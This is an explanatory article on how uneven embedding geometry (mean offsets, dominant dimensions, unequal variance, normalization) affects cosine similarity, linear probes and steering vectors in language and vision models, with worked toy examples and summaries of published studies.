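# How uneven embedding geometry affects the analysis of concept directions

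## What are embeddings, concept directions and cosine similarity?

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, a sentence or a picture, into a vector called its embedding. This is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands, that gives the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. In a trained model, the embeddings of inputs with related meanings tend to lie near each other. Some concepts, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement, seem to correspond to directions in the space. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks represent, use these concept directions to detect concepts and to change what a model writes. They also measure the angles between directions, taking a small angle as a sign that two concepts are related and a right angle as a sign that they are independent.

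Those angles depend on how the embeddings are distributed. In real models, the embeddings are often centered well away from the origin and spread much further in some directions than in others. Researchers disagree about how much this affects conclusions about concepts.

### Where the vectors come from

The simplest embeddings represent single words. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) used embeddings from a small network that predicted the next word in broadcast news and stored one fixed vector for each of its 82,000 words. Most language models today are transformers, whose vectors change with context. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), starts with a stored vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector (*Steering Language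 Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023), and the running vectors together form the residual stream. These intermediate vectors, or activations, are also embeddings in the broad sense, because each one represents an input as a point in a space.

Anyone who studies activations has to choose a layer and a token position. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They ran a model on a true statement and a false one, swapped one activation at a time between the runs, and checked whether the model's answer shifted between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Swaps at the end of the statement shifted the answer, so for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 they used the activation at the closing punctuation mark in layer 15.

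A language model has a second vector for each token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector, which it uses to produce output. It takes the dot product of each unembedding vector with the final activation to get a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) writes this as P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation for the text x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the token y.

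CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), embeds images and text in a shared space. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each followed by a linear map into that space. The two were trained together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. This contrastive training pulls the embeddings of correct pairs together and pushes those of incorrect pairs apart. A batch of N pairs allows N × N pairings, of which only N are correct. CLIP's batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each training step involved about a billion pairings. CLIP scales every embedding to length one and scores a pairing by the cosine of the angle between its two vectors, multiplied by a learned constant. To classify a new image, a user embeds the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the name with the highest score. Image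 and text embeddings still end up in separate regions of the shared space, and researchers call this separation the modality gap.

### Angles, averages and spread

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so a and b both have length 5. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths:

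cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so doubling a from (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96.

Two further quantities describe a whole set of embeddings. Suppose a model gave four film reviews the following two-dimensional embeddings (the numbers are invented):

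| Review | Embedding | Embedding minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Long, positive | (14, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Short, positive | (6, 1) | (−4, 0) |
| Long, negative | (14, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Short, negative | (6, −1) | (−4, −2) |

The mean is the coordinate-by-coordinate average, here (10, 1). The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the mean, which is 16 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, here (8 + 0 + 0 + 8) / 4 = 4. A positive covariance means the two tend to rise together. The covariance matrix Σ contains these variances and covariances, with rows (16, 4) and (4, 2). The variance along the direction of any unit vector u is uᵀΣu.

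### Three meanings of "linear representation"

The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in this sense in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Park and colleagues pointed out that the phrase covers at least three different claims.

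One claim is that a concept corresponds to a constant offset between pairs of words. If gender is a direction, the step from "king" to "queen" should match the step from "man" to "woman". Mikolov and colleagues tested this with 8,000 grammatical analogies of the form "see is to saw as return is to what?". They scaled the word vectors to unit length, added the offset of the known pair to the third word, and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Their best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time. Scores vary a good deal with the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the unembedding vectors of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and found a shared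 offset for all but one, the relation between a thing and its part.

Another claim is that a linear probe can detect the concept from an embedding. A linear probe is a weight vector w whose dot product with the embedding predicts whether the concept is present. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes on the model's activations predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers described the pieces differently, as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

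The last claim, about control, is that adding a concept's vector to an activation should change that concept in the output and leave unrelated concepts alone. Park and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the fragment "Long live the", which the model would have completed with "king", and added a male-to-female vector at increasing strength. At a strength of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word, and at 0.4, "king" was no longer among the five most likely.

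Park and colleagues proved that the three claims are linked at the model's final layer, given a suitable inner product (a generalized dot product, which fixes what counts as a right angle). Outside that setting, one claim can hold without the others. Lee and colleagues stress that a probe may succeed because the information is present, even though the model never uses it. Some concepts also have no single direction, such as the days of the week, which several models represent on a circle. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims linearity to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset. That seems right, as the Othello case illustrates.

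### Computing a direction from labeled examples

The most direct estimate of a concept's direction is the mean difference, which is the average of the embeddings with the concept minus the average of those without it. For the four reviews, the positive embeddings average (10, 2) and the negative ones average (10, 0), so the mean difference for sentiment is (0, 2).

Fitting a linear probe requires optimization, usually logistic regression, which converts the score w·x + b into a probability and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a variant that first subtracts the mean from the activations and omits b, so the dividing plane passes through the origin.

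The two methods give different results on the reviews. Scoring each review by its dot product with the mean difference gives 6 and 2 for the positive reviews and 2 and −2 for the negative ones, so the short positive review ties with the long negative one. The weight vector (−1, 4) separates the classes, giving −2 for both positive reviews and −10 for both negative ones. It cancels the effect of length because it is perpendicular to (8, 2), the step from a short review to a long one. Marks and Tegmark describe this behavior in general. When a line can separate the classes, logistic regression converges on the separator with the widest margin. This separator tilts away from any other feature that would interfere, so it may not be the direction along which the concept itself varies. They also show that multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix computed within the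 two classes gives a better classifier for data like the training data.

A steering vector is any vector v that an experimenter adds to the activations, h → h + αv, where α sets the strength. Early steering vectors were the difference in activations between two prompts, such as "love" and "hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages such differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise and adds the result at every token after the prompt. That average is a mean difference, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses as the simple and well-supported choice. In the invented example, adding the mean difference, (0, 2), to either negative review gives exactly the positive review of the same length. Adding the probe's weights to the short negative review instead gives (5, 3), which matches no review in the set.

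Real models show something similar. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) estimated directions for 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model. Mean differences and probes detected the concepts about equally well, with average scores of 0.942 and 0.940 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at steering, mean differences scored more than twice as high as probes, 0.239 against 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2, though both scored far below simply prompting the model (0.894).

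Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a mean difference and a probe are mathematically different kinds of object. A mean difference is a displacement from one point to another, while a probe is a rule for scoring points. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they respond in opposite ways to a change of coordinates. If we divide the first coordinate of every review by 4, the mean difference stays at (0, 2), but the probe has to become (−4, 4) to give the same scores as before. The cosine similarity between them falls from 0.97 to 0.71, although nothing about the reviews or the classification has changed. Yao and colleagues observe that constant offsets and linear readability make sense without angles. Angles enter through the evidence that researchers offer for these properties.

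### The two parts of anisotropy

Embeddings are isotropic if they spread evenly around the origin. Most real embeddings are anisotropic, and their anisotropy has two parts: a mean offset, which is the vector from the origin to the average embedding, and unequal variance across directions. Mu and Viswanath found both in every set of word embeddings they examined in *All-but-the-Top* (2017). Across five English sets, the length of the mean vector was 25% to 54% of the average length of a word vector. After they subtracted the mean, much of what remained lay in about ten of the 300 directions.

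The mean of the four review vectors lies about 10 units from the origin, so they all point roughly the same way. Every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, even the long positive review and the short negative one, which differ in both length and sentiment. Subtracting the mean, or centering, removes this effect. But the vectors still vary much more with length than with sentiment, so the cosine now mostly reflects length. Reviews of the same length have a cosine of 0.89, while reviews with the same sentiment have −0.89. Whitening centers the vectors and then applies a linear map that gives every direction equal variance, which brings both cosines to 0.

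This offset appears in real models. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that a language model's unembedding vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their own mean. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and compared the cluster centers. The average cosine between centers was 0.362 before centering and 0.002 after, and a vision model showed nearly the same pattern. They compare the effect to a distant galaxy, whose stars all appear in almost the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

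A single measure of anisotropy can miss either the embeddings' shared offset from the origin or their unequal variance across directions. The average cosine between random pairs of embeddings, a common measure, is sensitive to the offset. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) also uses IsoScore, which depends only on how evenly the variance is spread across directions and doesn't change if every embedding shifts by the same amount. Centering subtracts the same vector from every embedding, so that vector cancels in a mean difference between raw embeddings. Correcting for unequal variance in concept directions therefore requires a different method.

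Unequal variance also causes practical problems for cosine similarity. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine similarity with 18 other simple measures on 19 text encoders, checking each measure against labels showing which sentences matched in meaning. The best alternative's rank correlation with the labels was higher than cosine similarity's by an average of 0.001 on the ten encoders with well-spread variance, and by 0.055 on the nine where one dimension held an outsized share of the variance.

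Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in cosine similarity itself. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that in some linear models the cosines between embeddings are arbitrary, because rescaling the coordinates changes the cosines without changing the model's predictions. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the problem is training that never constrained the embeddings' angles, and that holding embeddings to unit length during training prevents this arbitrary rescaling. That argument applies better to CLIP, which trains on cosines, than to language models. Park and colleagues showed that applying any invertible linear map to a language model's unembedding vectors, with a compensating map on the final activations, leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

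Cosine similarity thus relies on two assumptions about the space. It measures angles from the origin, which may lie far outside the cloud of embeddings. It also weights every direction equally. A step of a given length counts the same along a direction in which embeddings hardly vary as along one in which they vary greatly, even when the small variation carries the concept.

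## How uneven are language-model embeddings, and why?

Mimno and Thompson (2017) reported that the vectors of word2vec, an early method that learns one fixed vector per word, point into a narrow cone instead of spreading in all directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, looked for the same pattern in three models whose embeddings change with context: ELMo, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions; BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words; and GPT-2, a transformer that predicts the next word. For each layer, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine similarity between the vectors of 1,000 randomly drawn word occurrences. Evenly spread vectors would average 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and almost 1 in layer 12. The average was also generally higher in the upper layers of ELMo and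 BERT than in their lower layers. Only ELMo's input layer, which encodes a word's spelling and ignores its context, had evenly spread vectors. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured 0.997 for GPT-2's last layer, 0.821 for BERT's and only 0.059 for word2vec.

When the average is this high, a high cosine doesn't by itself show that two words are similar. In a layer where random words average 0.99, two occurrences of "bank" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average pair of random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from each similarity score. After that subtraction, words from the same sentence in GPT-2 were no more similar to each other than random words.

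### Dominant dimensions

A handful of coordinates can bring the average cosine between token vectors close to 1, so a high average doesn't show that the whole space has collapsed. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) demonstrated this in *All Bark and No Bite*. The dot product in a cosine has one term per coordinate, and they averaged each term's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a transformer whose vectors have 768 coordinates, a single coordinate contributed about 99% of the average cosine. In word2vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed much more than a tenth.

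In XLNet's last layer, the largest coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Together, those 767 add about 460 to a vector's squared length, and the largest adds 180² = 32,400. If the largest coordinate were always 180, two tokens with nothing else in common would have a cosine of 32,400 / 32,860, or about 0.99. Researchers often call such extreme values massive activations.

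A large coordinate distorts cosine comparisons more when its value varies from token to token. If it were constant, it would raise every cosine by a similar amount and leave the order of the pairs mostly intact. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this distortion by deleting the top coordinates and measuring how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. In XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% after one deletion. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. In the input layers of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, the figure stayed above 99%.

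The same coordinates had little effect on the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates changed almost nothing. The mismatch between a coordinate's dominance and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT. These coordinates did track whether a token was a period and whether it came first in the input, so a cosine between two activations can depend heavily on punctuation and position. The test covered only the last four layers, so earlier layers may still use these coordinates.

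### Mean cosine and IsoScore

One line of algebra shows why the random-pair average responds mainly to the mean offset. Scale all N embeddings to unit length and call the results u₁, …, u_N. If we average over all pairs, including each vector's pairing with itself (which hardly matters when N is large), we get

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ = ‖(1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ‖²

The right-hand side is the squared length of the average unit vector, so it is 0 for any cloud whose unit vectors sum to zero, however stretched the cloud is.

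Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, in *IsoScore*, built their score from the variances alone. The calculation rotates the data onto its principal components, which are uncorrelated axes ordered by variance, and lists the variance along each. It then rescales the list to a fixed length and computes its distance from a list of equal variances. The final score runs from 0 for a straight line to 1 for equal variance in all n directions. Their formula simplifies to

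IsoScore = (d − 1) / (n − 1)

where d is the effective dimension, (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²), roughly the number of directions over which the variance is spread. Here tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Two invented clouds of four points show how far the measures can diverge:

| Cloud | Points | Mean cosine | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted square | (11, 1), (11, −1), (9, 1), (9, −1) | 0.99 | 1 |
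| Centered strip | (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1), (−10, −1) | 0 | 0.02 |

The square has a variance of 1 in both directions, so its effective dimension is 2 and its IsoScore is perfect. But it sits far from the origin, so by mean cosine it is about as uneven as a cloud can be. The strip has variances of 100 and 1, which give an effective dimension of 101² / 10,001 = 1.02, so it is about as uneven as possible by IsoScore. It is perfectly even by mean cosine because it is centered on the origin.

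A study that reports two measures may still cover only one of these properties. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) treats raw cosines between pieces of code as unreliable because of anisotropy. It uses the mean cosine and the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Both measures respond to the offset, so the strip would score 0 on both.

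Rudman and colleagues applied IsoScore to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and every layer scored below 0.18. They found no significant decline in score from early to late layers, whereas embeddings appear to get more uneven with depth when measured by mean cosine. They also disputed a finding by Biś and colleagues (2021) that subtracting the mean makes embeddings almost perfectly isotropic. Centering doesn't change the variances, and the score used for that finding is close to 1 for centered data even when the variances are very unequal.

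IsoScore is also limited, because a score near zero may come from one or two dominant dimensions and doesn't tell us how evenly the rest of the space is filled. The effective dimension behind the score squares the variances, so a single coordinate that holds half of the total variance keeps the effective dimension below 4 and the IsoScore under 0.004, even if the other 767 coordinates have equal variances.

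### Measurements on newer models

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports the mean cosine for the input embedding tables (the stored token vectors) of six models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Mean cosine | Length of mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | 0.01 | 0.25 |

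GPT-OSS-120B probably has very long embeddings that are only modestly aligned. Its mean cosine of 0.05 implies that if every embedding were scaled to unit length, their mean would have a length of only about 0.22. The paper uses the last column to argue that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, excluding SmolLM2. That seems wrong, because the length of a mean vector also depends on the lengths of the vectors being averaged.

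Apart from SmolLM2's, these values are low, but they don't show that the problem is gone in newer models. The older models had comparatively even input tables too, and their extreme cosines appeared in the upper layers. A low mean cosine can also occur with unequal variance, as the strip shows.

### Rare tokens and word frequency

Gao and colleagues (2019) offered an early explanation, which Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) summarize in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*: tokens that rarely or never occur in the training text push the embeddings in a shared direction. The push comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Suppose the final activation is λ, the correct next token is y, and the model gives each token k a probability p_k. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the unembedding vectors as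 follows:

γ(y) ← γ(y) + η(1 − p_y)λ

γ(k) ← γ(k) − ηp_k λ, for every other token k

Each training step moves the correct token's embedding toward the activation and all the others away from it, with a push proportional to the probability the model gives each token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained model gives each one a probability of about 1/50,000. For a token that occurs once in a million steps, the pushes over those steps would add up to 20 if that probability stayed the same, while the single pull would be about 1. The imbalance shrinks as the model learns how rare the token is, but a token that never occurs is only pushed away. If the activations share an average direction, the embeddings of rare tokens all drift in the opposite direction.

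This explanation is incomplete, because the updates in each step sum to zero. The pull on the correct token, 1 − p_y, equals the combined push on the rest. Plain gradient descent would therefore move rare tokens one way and common tokens the other, leaving the average unembedding vector unchanged. But language models are usually trained with an optimizer such as AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient size. This enlarges the tiny steps of rare tokens relative to those of common ones, so the steps no longer cancel. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, note that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) identified these running estimates as a major contributor to anisotropy.

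Some models use the same table for input and output, so the drift affects their input embeddings directly. The data in *Kronecker Embeddings* are consistent with this, since the two models with the lowest mean cosines, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, have separate tables. But these two are also much larger than the three small models, and six models are too few to tell whether the separate tables or the size explains the lower cosines.

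Word frequency also affects how much an embedding moves during training. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked tokens' input embeddings across saved versions of each model, excluding early training, and measured how far each embedding moved from its own average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of next-word predictors, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model that predicts hidden words, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's balanced mix of languages weakens the effect, though its different training task could also explain the result.

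They also extracted concept directions from the activations during training and found that the gradient was unusually strong along them. Training may therefore keep stretching the space along directions that already represent concepts. That would help explain unequal variance, which the rare-token account mostly doesn't explain because it describes a shared drift.

### Is anisotropy inherent to self-attention?

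Godey and colleagues argued that token frequencies can't fully explain the unevenness. They examined transformers that build their representations from characters or bytes, where rare tokens should matter much less. All of them had a clearly raised mean cosine in at least one layer, and models that used only characters or bytes for both input and output seemed to have even higher values. In transformers trained on speech, the mean cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were anisotropic in at least one layer, but MiT was close to even and ViT had low mean cosines in all its layers. Most convolutional networks, an older design for images, were also even.

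Godey and colleagues propose a mechanism involving the queries and keys of self-attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a query and a key vector. The dot products of one token's query with all the keys, after a softmax, determine how much information that token receives from each token. Godey and colleagues fed random embeddings into an untrained transformer block and added the same vector to all of them. As they made this vector longer, attention concentrated on fewer tokens. The block's outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine than its inputs, whatever the length of the added vector. In saved versions of BERT from different stages of training, the average query and average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last, while attention grew more concentrated. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favors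 concentrated attention and that this produces the drift.

A large average key can't have that effect, though. Split a query into its average and a remainder, q̄ + δq, and a key into k̄ + δk. For a given query, every term that contains k̄ is the same for all keys, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining terms are q̄·δk + δq·δk. The first is the same for every query, so a large average query can make all tokens attend to the same few keys. In the saved versions of BERT, drift and concentrated attention develop together, which leaves open how much one causes the other.

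Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found a counterexample in the large Pythia models, whose embeddings are isotropic. They traced this to the final layer normalization, which rescales the activation just before the model scores the tokens, and found that training tunes this step toward isotropy. They also found that anisotropic models don't develop as earlier theories predicted.

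Anisotropy also occurs in models without self-attention. Ethayarajh found it in ELMo in 2019. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. A cosine of 0.9999 means an angle of less than one degree, compared with about eight degrees for 0.99.

So self-attention is neither necessary for anisotropy nor enough to guarantee it in a model's final embeddings, and calling anisotropy "inherent" is too strong. The weaker claim that attention can preserve or amplify an existing offset still holds. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Godey and colleagues looked for unevenness in any layer, while Machina and Mercer's explanation concerns a step after all the attention layers. A model could have very uneven activations in its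 middle layers and evenly spread ones at the end.

Changing the pattern of attention doesn't reliably reduce anisotropy. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) starts from the idea that letting Llama models attend to later words as well as earlier ones might reduce it, but in two of the modified versions, the embeddings of words from the same sentence still grew more alike from layer to layer.

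Ordinary training settings also affect how uneven the embeddings are. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models and measured the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix. Effective rank is an entropy-based estimate of how many directions a matrix uses. Larger batches (more text per training step) consistently raised the effective rank, while weaker weight decay (less pull on the weights toward zero) lowered it substantially. The effective rank of the final-layer activations varied much less. They computed effective rank without first subtracting the mean, so it reflects both the mean's offset from zero and the unequal variance across directions.

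### Which parts carry information?

The mean offset of the unembedding vectors does not affect the output. Adding the same vector c to every unembedding vector γ(y) changes every token's score by the same amount, λ·c, where λ is the final activation, and the softmax cancels the change. An offset in the final activations does affect the output. If we write λ as μ + δ, where μ is the average over all texts, a token's score becomes μ·γ(y) + δ·γ(y). The first term is the same for every text, so it raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount. A model can use this term to favor common words, which improves prediction but gives no information about the concepts in a particular text.

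Dominant dimensions carry some information about punctuation and position, but researchers comparing word meanings rarely want it. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardized every coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cosines agreed better with human judgments of word similarity in all but BERT's early layers. A few coordinates had evidently masked information about meaning that the embeddings already contained.

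Unequal variance is harder to dismiss, because concepts can produce it. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, showed mathematically and in experiments that isotropy is incompatible with clusters, and that enforcing it hurts linear classification. If positive and negative reviews form two tight, well-separated groups, the embeddings vary much more along the line between the groups than in other directions. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests that the best degree of isotropy depends on the task, and that recent text encoders produce more or less isotropic embeddings depending on the instruction they receive.

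Much of the unevenness in unembedding matrices looks incidental. Among the 28-million-parameter models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, some had nearly the same prediction error even though their effective ranks ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. The best models usually had high ranks, but so did many poor ones. Very low ranks did have a practical drawback in the smallest models, which lost much more accuracy when the researchers stored their weights at lower precision.

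## What happens to concept directions when embeddings are scaled to unit length?

Dividing an embedding by its length keeps its direction and places it on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. CLIP and similar contrastive models do this as their last step, and language models do something close to it at every layer. Cosine similarity has the same effect on unnormalized embeddings.

### Normalization inside language models

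Most current language models keep the running activation at its full length and give each layer a normalized copy. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe LayerNorm, which predates RMSNorm, as a series of geometric steps. For an activation with d coordinates, LayerNorm subtracts the average coordinate from each one, which removes the component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). It then rescales the result to length √d, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and adds a learned shift. The subtraction differs from centering because it uses the average within one vector rather than the average across many vectors.

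RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, has no subtraction and no shift:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ √d · x / ‖x‖

Here g is the list of gains and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that the activations were, on average, already perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), so subtracting the mean made little difference. Rescaling had a large effect. Activations grew longer from layer to layer, and normalization cut the standard deviation of their lengths by a factor of 10 to 100.

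*Traveling Words* (2023) explains that the gains turn the sphere into an ellipsoid and that LayerNorm's shift moves its center away from the origin. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that every RMSNorm output lies on an ellipsoid centered at the origin. According to *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026), this ellipsoid is a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute value. Unequal gains also change angles. With gains of 2 and 1, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The angle between two activations therefore depends on whether a researcher measures it before or after normalization.

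### The contrastive loss and its temperature

In contrastive models the embeddings do lie on a plain unit sphere. For a batch of N pairs with unit text embeddings t₁, …, t_N and unit image embeddings i₁, …, i_N, the loss for text j is

L_j = −log [ exp(t_j·i_j / τ) / Σₖ exp(t_j·iₖ / τ) ]

CLIP averages this loss for each text with the corresponding loss for each image. It multiplies its cosines by a learned constant, 1/τ, so the temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in cosine affects the loss. Suppose a text has a cosine of 0.3 with its own image and 0.2 with another. At τ = 1, the correct image gets e^0.1, or about 1.1, times the weight of the other. At τ = 0.01, it gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight. Without the unit-length constraint, a model could sharpen the contrast by making its vectors longer.

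The logarithm splits the loss into two terms:

L_j = −t_j·i_j / τ + log Σₖ exp(t_j·iₖ / τ)

The first term rewards alignment, which means placing matched pairs close together. The second rewards uniformity, which means spreading embeddings apart. Wang and Isola (2020) introduced these names in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They measured alignment by the average squared distance between the members of a matched pair, and uniformity by the logarithm of the average of exp(−2‖x − y‖²) over random pairs. They proved that as the number of mismatched examples grows without limit, the loss separates into one part that is lowest when the members of each pair coincide and another that is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, which would make them isotropic.

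Real embeddings are far from uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024), the mean image embedding before scaling is 0.94 times as long as the typical distance of an image embedding from that mean. The ratio for text is 1.03. These ratios imply an average cosine of about 0.5 between two random images or two random texts, whereas a uniform distribution would give 0.

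Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. A finite dataset can't cover a continuous sphere, and Wang and Isola point out that data with too few degrees of freedom can't fill it either. For instance, the embeddings of photographs of a single object on a turntable lie along a curve. CLIP's loss also compares images only with texts, so it doesn't directly push two images apart.

Levi and Gilboa emphasize false negatives, which are image–caption pairs that training treats as mismatched even though they fit, such as when two beach photographs in a batch have interchangeable captions. Pushing such pairs far apart makes the model confidently wrong. To test this, they moved all the image embeddings of a trained CLIP model along the line through their mean and the origin, and recalculated the loss on 5,000 image–caption pairs. Moving the embeddings toward the origin lowered the loss on pairs that the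 model matched correctly and raised it on the others. The total loss was lowest near the original position, but that is weak evidence because training had already minimized nearly the same loss. The opposite effects on correct and incorrect matches are better evidence that the mean's offset from the origin helps with ambiguous pairs.

### Equal additions have unequal effects

Let v be a unit concept direction, and let z be a perpendicular unit vector that represents everything else in the embedding. Adding the concept with strength a gives z + av, which has length √(1 + a²), so its cosine with v after rescaling is a / √(1 + a²).

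| Amount added (a) | Cosine with v | Angle from z | Remaining component along z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 63° | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 72° | 0.32 |

Adding the first unit of the concept direction raises the embedding's cosine with that direction by 0.71, while adding the third raises it by only 0.05. Scaling to unit length also shrinks the rest of the embedding, even though the addition was perpendicular to it.

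The effect depends on the original length too. If z has length r, the cosine becomes a / √(r² + a²), so one unit of the concept gives a cosine of 0.10 when r is 10. A constant offset in the original space therefore varies on the sphere. In the invented film reviews, changing the sentiment moved the second coordinate by 2 for both long and short reviews before scaling. After scaling, it moved that coordinate by 0.14 for the long reviews and 0.33 for the short ones.

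Scaling affects linear probes less. If a probe classifies an embedding x by the sign of w·x + b, dividing this expression by the length of x gives w·u + b / ‖x‖, where u is the scaled embedding. When b is 0, the same weights classify every scaled embedding as before. Otherwise the correct threshold varies with the original length, and one fixed threshold may no longer work. Two embeddings that differ only in length become identical, so no probe can tell them apart.

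### What does length carry?

For some commonly studied concepts, an activation's length carries almost no information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on the activations of seven language models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a sentiment probe was 92.5% accurate on the original activations, 92.4% on activations scaled to unit length and 53.4% on length alone, where chance is about 50%. The pattern was similar across the models, including Gemma-2-9B, whose activations vary much more in length. Concepts of degree or quantity could still depend on length.

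Activation length varies with token position. In Llama and Qwen models, the activation at the first token of a prompt has an unusual length, often a very large one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of activation length was about 7% of the mean at the last prompt token but 479% across all prompt tokens.

Length also affects how much later layers change an activation's direction. Adding a layer output of length 1 to a perpendicular activation turns the activation by 27° if its length is 2, but by only 6° if its length is 10. Two activations with the same direction can therefore end up with different directions a few layers later, even if their lengths encode no concept.

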